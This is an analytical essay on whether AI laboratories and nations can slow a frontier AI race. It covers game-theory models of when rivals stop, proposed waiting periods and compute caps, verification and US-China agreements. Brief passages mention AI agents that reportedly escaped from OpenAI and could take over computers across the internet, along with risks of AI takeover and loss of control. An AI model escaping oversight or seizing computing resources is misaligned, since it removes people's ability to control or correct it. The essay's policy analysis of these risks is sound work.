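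Each firm compares the hazard rate of the disaster with the rate at which its profits would grow if it continued while its rival stopped. While the profit growth rate is higher, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. If both would nevertheless be better off stopping together, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Once the hazard rate is higher, each firm would rather stop, but only if the other stops too, so the obstacle is now a lack of trust between them.

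One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how much this matters, if we read its unit of time as a year. Better technology raises profits by 30 percent a year, and taking customers from the rival adds another 50 percent. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year. Two firms that could bind themselves to a common date would stop when the hazard reached 0.3. Competing firms go on until it reaches 0.8:

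stopping together: ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 1 year

competing: ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.4 ≈ 3.5 years

The total chance of disaster is 22 percent if the firms stop after one year and 78 percent if they stop after three and a half. Between those two points, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. After that, they would keep going only if they mistrusted each other.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past three and a half years, because a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and want to stop too. This visibility prevents an endless race, but removing the two and a half years that competition added would take a binding agreement or a regulator.

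*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also puts most of the blame on competition. In its model, racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on research. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinating laboratories. Laboratories also slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings at once, since none can then get ahead. However, publishing everything would also give dangerous methods to people outside the laboratories.

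### Slow news and mistrust

A laboratory that stops improving its models may look much the same from outside for months. Until its rival notices, it loses ground and still faces the danger from the rival's work. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms are slow enough to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster, because neither gains by stopping alone. If detection is faster, they always stop eventually. But each prefers to stop second, so they race too far, by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay in detection.

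All this assumes that each firm knows the other is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility of a rival that will never stop, which they call "crazy". An AI laboratory would behave this way if its chief merely shared Huang's estimate that the danger is zero.

The table gives the results for their main example, in which a firm takes an average of two years to learn that its rival has stopped. The percentages follow from their formulas.

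| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9 percent | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9 to 17 percent | Willing firms may stop together at once, or race until disaster, depending on what each expects |
| Above 17 percent | Stopping first can pay, and two willing firms are unlikely to race forever |

If each firm thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be willing, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most about 4 percent. These thresholds are low because the example assumes an extreme hazard rate of 1 a year. Racing firms therefore expect to survive for about a year, so even a slim chance of a joint stop is worth a lot to them. At a hazard rate of 0.6, stopping first is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 38 percent likely to be willing. People who think AI is less dangerous therefore need more trust before they will stop first.

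As transparency increases, the outcome can get worse before it improves. Two firms can agree to stop on the same day without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. If firms learn sooner whether a rival has stopped, each has more reason to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But each is also more tempted to break an agreement to stop together, because it can carry on for a while and check whether the other has really stopped.

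Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a rival's actions takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, an agreement to stop together can hold, because checking takes too long. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, the agreement breaks down and both firms race to disaster. Below about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. In this example, the problem disappears once the chance is above about 12 percent, so it mainly concerns rivals who deeply distrust each other. For them, slow inspections might be worse than none, and moving to fast inspections in one step would be better.

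The model assumes that both firms know exactly how dangerous the technology is, whereas AI companies disagree about this. It also assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop, though an AI system already in use might stay dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger persists, firms care only about how much more risk further progress would add. High background danger then prolongs the race, because the firms have less to lose.

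### The case for racing and against it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score the possible outcomes for a country, first as advocates of racing see them and then as they see them themselves.

| Outcome for a country | Advocates of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Only it races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

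By the advocates' scores, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a mutual race a lower score because they think it is much more dangerous than advocates admit. Besides machines that escape control, they list misuse by the winner, a preventive war started by the side that is losing, a breakdown caused by many smaller disruptions, and the gradual loss of human influence. Solving the alignment problem would directly remove only the danger of machines with the wrong goals. Racing also leaves less time to solve that problem. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

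Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for winning because a lead may not bring domination. Defeating a nuclear-armed rival may take a very large lead, and large leads are hard to keep because a government can steal a model or sabotage a data centre. On a five-level security scale that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, AI companies generally reach level two or three, but only level five would stop the best-equipped states.

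On their scores, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it should still race if its rival does. The country's own behaviour matters too, because racing can persuade the rival that it has to race as well. Suppose the rival races with probability q<sub>1</sub> if we race and q<sub>0</sub> if we don't. Racing is then worth 3 − 2q<sub>1</sub> on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3q<sub>0</sub>, so holding back is better if

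q<sub>0</sub> < ⅔ q<sub>1</sub>.

Restraint is the better choice if it cuts the chance that the rival races by more than a third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the exact scores, so the one third is only an illustration. But it shows that the two sides need to argue about how much restraint would change the rival's behavior. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought the race had not really begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between countries. Their case for restraint is weaker if China is already committed to racing whatever America does.

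They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and the best defence of racing assumes such a rival. Suppose a careful country's project would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's 20 percent. If the rival will go ahead anyway, the careful country makes the world more dangerous by stopping and letting it win. Staying ahead may also give the careful country better defences. Amodei argues that well-made AI systems will be among the best protection against badly made ones.

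Amodei adds that a leading company can make its rivals more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. But he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

This defence depends on the leader staying careful. If it has to cut corners to stay ahead, its own risk may also rise to 20 percent, in which case its victory would make the world no safer. Some people would still prefer a democracy to win, because they fear a permanent dictatorship as much as a catastrophe. Others think extinction is so much worse than defeat that a mutual race is the worst outcome, so a country should hold back even if its rival won't.

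Another way to restrain a determined rival, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, is for states to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, starting with cyberattacks and keeping missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but would only delay such projects, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge, visible data centres unnecessary. The plan could also start a war if one government wrongly believed that another was hiding a project.

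### The pacing proposals of 2026

In their July 2026 letter, the laboratory employees asked the US government only to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that, when they assessed the letter, they found evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does AI research by itself, but thought the case for a great acceleration was less clear.

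A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options for America. The project is a group that forecasts AI progress, and it gave example numbers for three of them:

1. Pause the improvement of the most capable models and use all computing power to serve customers.
2. Reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
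3. Let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.
4. Limit the existential risk from each company to 1 percent a month, with outside assessors making the estimate.

Even under a limit of 1 percent a month, three companies that each ran that risk for a year would create a total chance of catastrophe of about 30 percent. Assessors would also have to measure a risk that experts now estimate at anywhere from zero to near certainty. Limits on computing power avoid that problem because inspectors can count chips.

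*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed in November that companies spend no more than 15 percent of their computing power on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI-driven progress by a year. They think a year would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up more lasting measures.

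Any such cap needs reliable figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the reports. He argues that almost every form of pacing depends on this, since a company could otherwise do forbidden research on unmonitored chips. The reports would also let companies learn sooner that a rival had slowed down. Auditors may struggle to classify some of the work, though, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

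In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly as the ones that escaped from OpenAI might be able to take over computers across the entire internet.

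His November essay outlined a law based on some of this. Its most original proposal was a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors. A government agency could extend the period. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic also adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

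Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these measures would gain. He gives medians, with a lot of uncertainty, and assumes that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
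| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The training delay achieves even less. Lifland's model suggests that it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers carry on working in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A waiting period that gains two months falls far short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, so it makes sense mainly as a start that a regulator can extend. For accelerationists, so short a wait means that the proposal would barely delay a cure. Anyone who thinks even this wait would make America lose the race must believe that America's lead is very small.

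### A cap on danger and a cap on delay

Governments would like to promise both that pacing will keep the danger below some limit and that it won't let a rival overtake them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that these promises can conflict. Making a very capable model safe enough takes a certain amount of safety research. If that research goes slowly, it may not be finished before the rival catches up.

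Gan gives an example that starts with the first AI able to do all of a software engineer's work and ends with one that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that people permanently lose control of AI. A regulator in the example wants to keep the hazard rate below about 0.05 a month and to reach every stage no more than 12 months late.

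Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers would therefore have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a laboratory spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least

5.8 halvings × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months.

The 18 months of development plus the permitted delay leave 30 months for safety research, so both promises look possible if the research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is only half as productive, it takes at least 34 months, and no plan can keep both. The regulator can't promise both unless it is sure that safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity.

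Gan's solution is for the laboratory to learn first, spending all its computing power on safety for a year and none on making models more capable. Gan assumes that the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples during that year. The laboratory can then follow its original schedule a year late with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, and spend the remaining seven eighths on safety.

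Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Even at 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original example. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

Despite its appeal, that plan would give customers nothing for the first 30 months. A company that depended on its sales would go bankrupt long before then unless a government or very patient investors supported it. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, a plan that sacrificed less service would be enough. The laboratory would study safety for seven and a half months and then resume development while serving customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five years' services, and this plan would also leave a risk of 8 percent.

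The numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan says they are not estimates. The project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the one year a rival would need to catch up. It also guessed that strict safety rules could cut the risk to 40 percent, and Gan used that guess to work out how productive safety research is. Gan's result therefore depends on the project's judgments being right. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give a typical risk of only 5 to 10 percent.

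The plan also depends on lessons from early models still applying to later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless, while research becomes three times as productive as models improve, it is better to develop for about nine months before pausing. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because people spend longer with risky models. In Gan's example, restricting AI research to old models would then add 17 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A slowdown therefore needs a serious safety research programme.

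### Making a deal with China

The AI Futures Project wants much more than a waiting period. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, which the project puts at four to eight months. The project therefore wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then to try very hard for an international agreement. If China were determined to race regardless, the project thinks America should resume, but go as slowly as it could without losing.

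Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and says little in his November essay about international agreements. Lifland takes this to mean that Amodei believes a slowdown within America could make the risk very small. The disagreement is mostly about how long safety research will take. America might manage most of it alone if it takes one or two years, but no lead over rivals would be long enough if it takes ten.

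America may be able to slow down more than its lead in months suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that its real advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, America could work three times as fast. It could then match China's pace while devoting only a ninth of its computing power to research.

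Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when America can't. If three American companies each had a third of America's computing power, each would have three times as much as a single Chinese project and would work about 1.7 times as fast. America would still have room to slow down, but much less. Its advantage would also shrink if China obtained more advanced chips despite American export controls.

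An agreement would remove the need to stay ahead, as long as each country could check on the other. The United States and the Soviet Union managed this in 1987, when they agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. But computers, unlike missiles, would improve considerably during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the longer a pause lasted, the less time a secret project would therefore need to reach the level at which AI development had stopped.

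On Gan's assumptions, computing power would grow sixteenfold in two years and research would go four times as fast, so a secret advance that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take three months. Inspectors who had plenty of time to catch a cheat in the first year might have too little in the third. A treaty could slow this growth by limiting the production of new chips as well as their use, but it would need more intrusive inspections and be harder to negotiate.

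### What governments have done

No government has yet agreed to slow down. President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September 2026, as the Associated Press reported, but in October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China. Later that month Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The White House has issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommends steps similar to his plan for evaluators inside companies.

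America and China have begun to talk about AI. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but neither country would learn from it whether the other had stopped training larger models, which is the information that matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

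In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. These duties mainly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the delay affects when companies must make such products safe more than how fast laboratories improve their best models.

American voters are more cautious than their government. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. That may give a pacing law a better chance, though Trump could still veto it.

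### Who would gain from a slower race

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry instead of the public. An established AI company might welcome expensive tests, for example, because a small competitor couldn't afford them. Karpf, who wants more regulation, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

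Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it supported regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture. Anthropic's recent sacrifices are weak evidence either way. Lifland estimates that its training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading after the November announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the new policy to do the company much harm.

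Whom a rule would restrict matters more than Amodei's motives. A pause that froze every company at its current level would protect the leader. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable models would hold back the leader while its competitors caught up. Costly tests for every model would hurt small firms most, so a law could exempt companies far behind the frontier. Leicht warns that as long as such details remain vague, opponents will claim that supporters of pacing want things they don't.

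Like Huang, investors have a stake in continuing the race, because they have already put enormous sums into it. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments that large give a company a strong reason to keep growing, whatever its chief executive writes about slowing down.

OpenAI says in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules. Karpf could agree. But governments know much less about the most advanced models than the companies do, so even an honest regulator would depend on the industry for information. Evaluators inside the laboratories would help only if someone else paid them and they were free to publish their findings.
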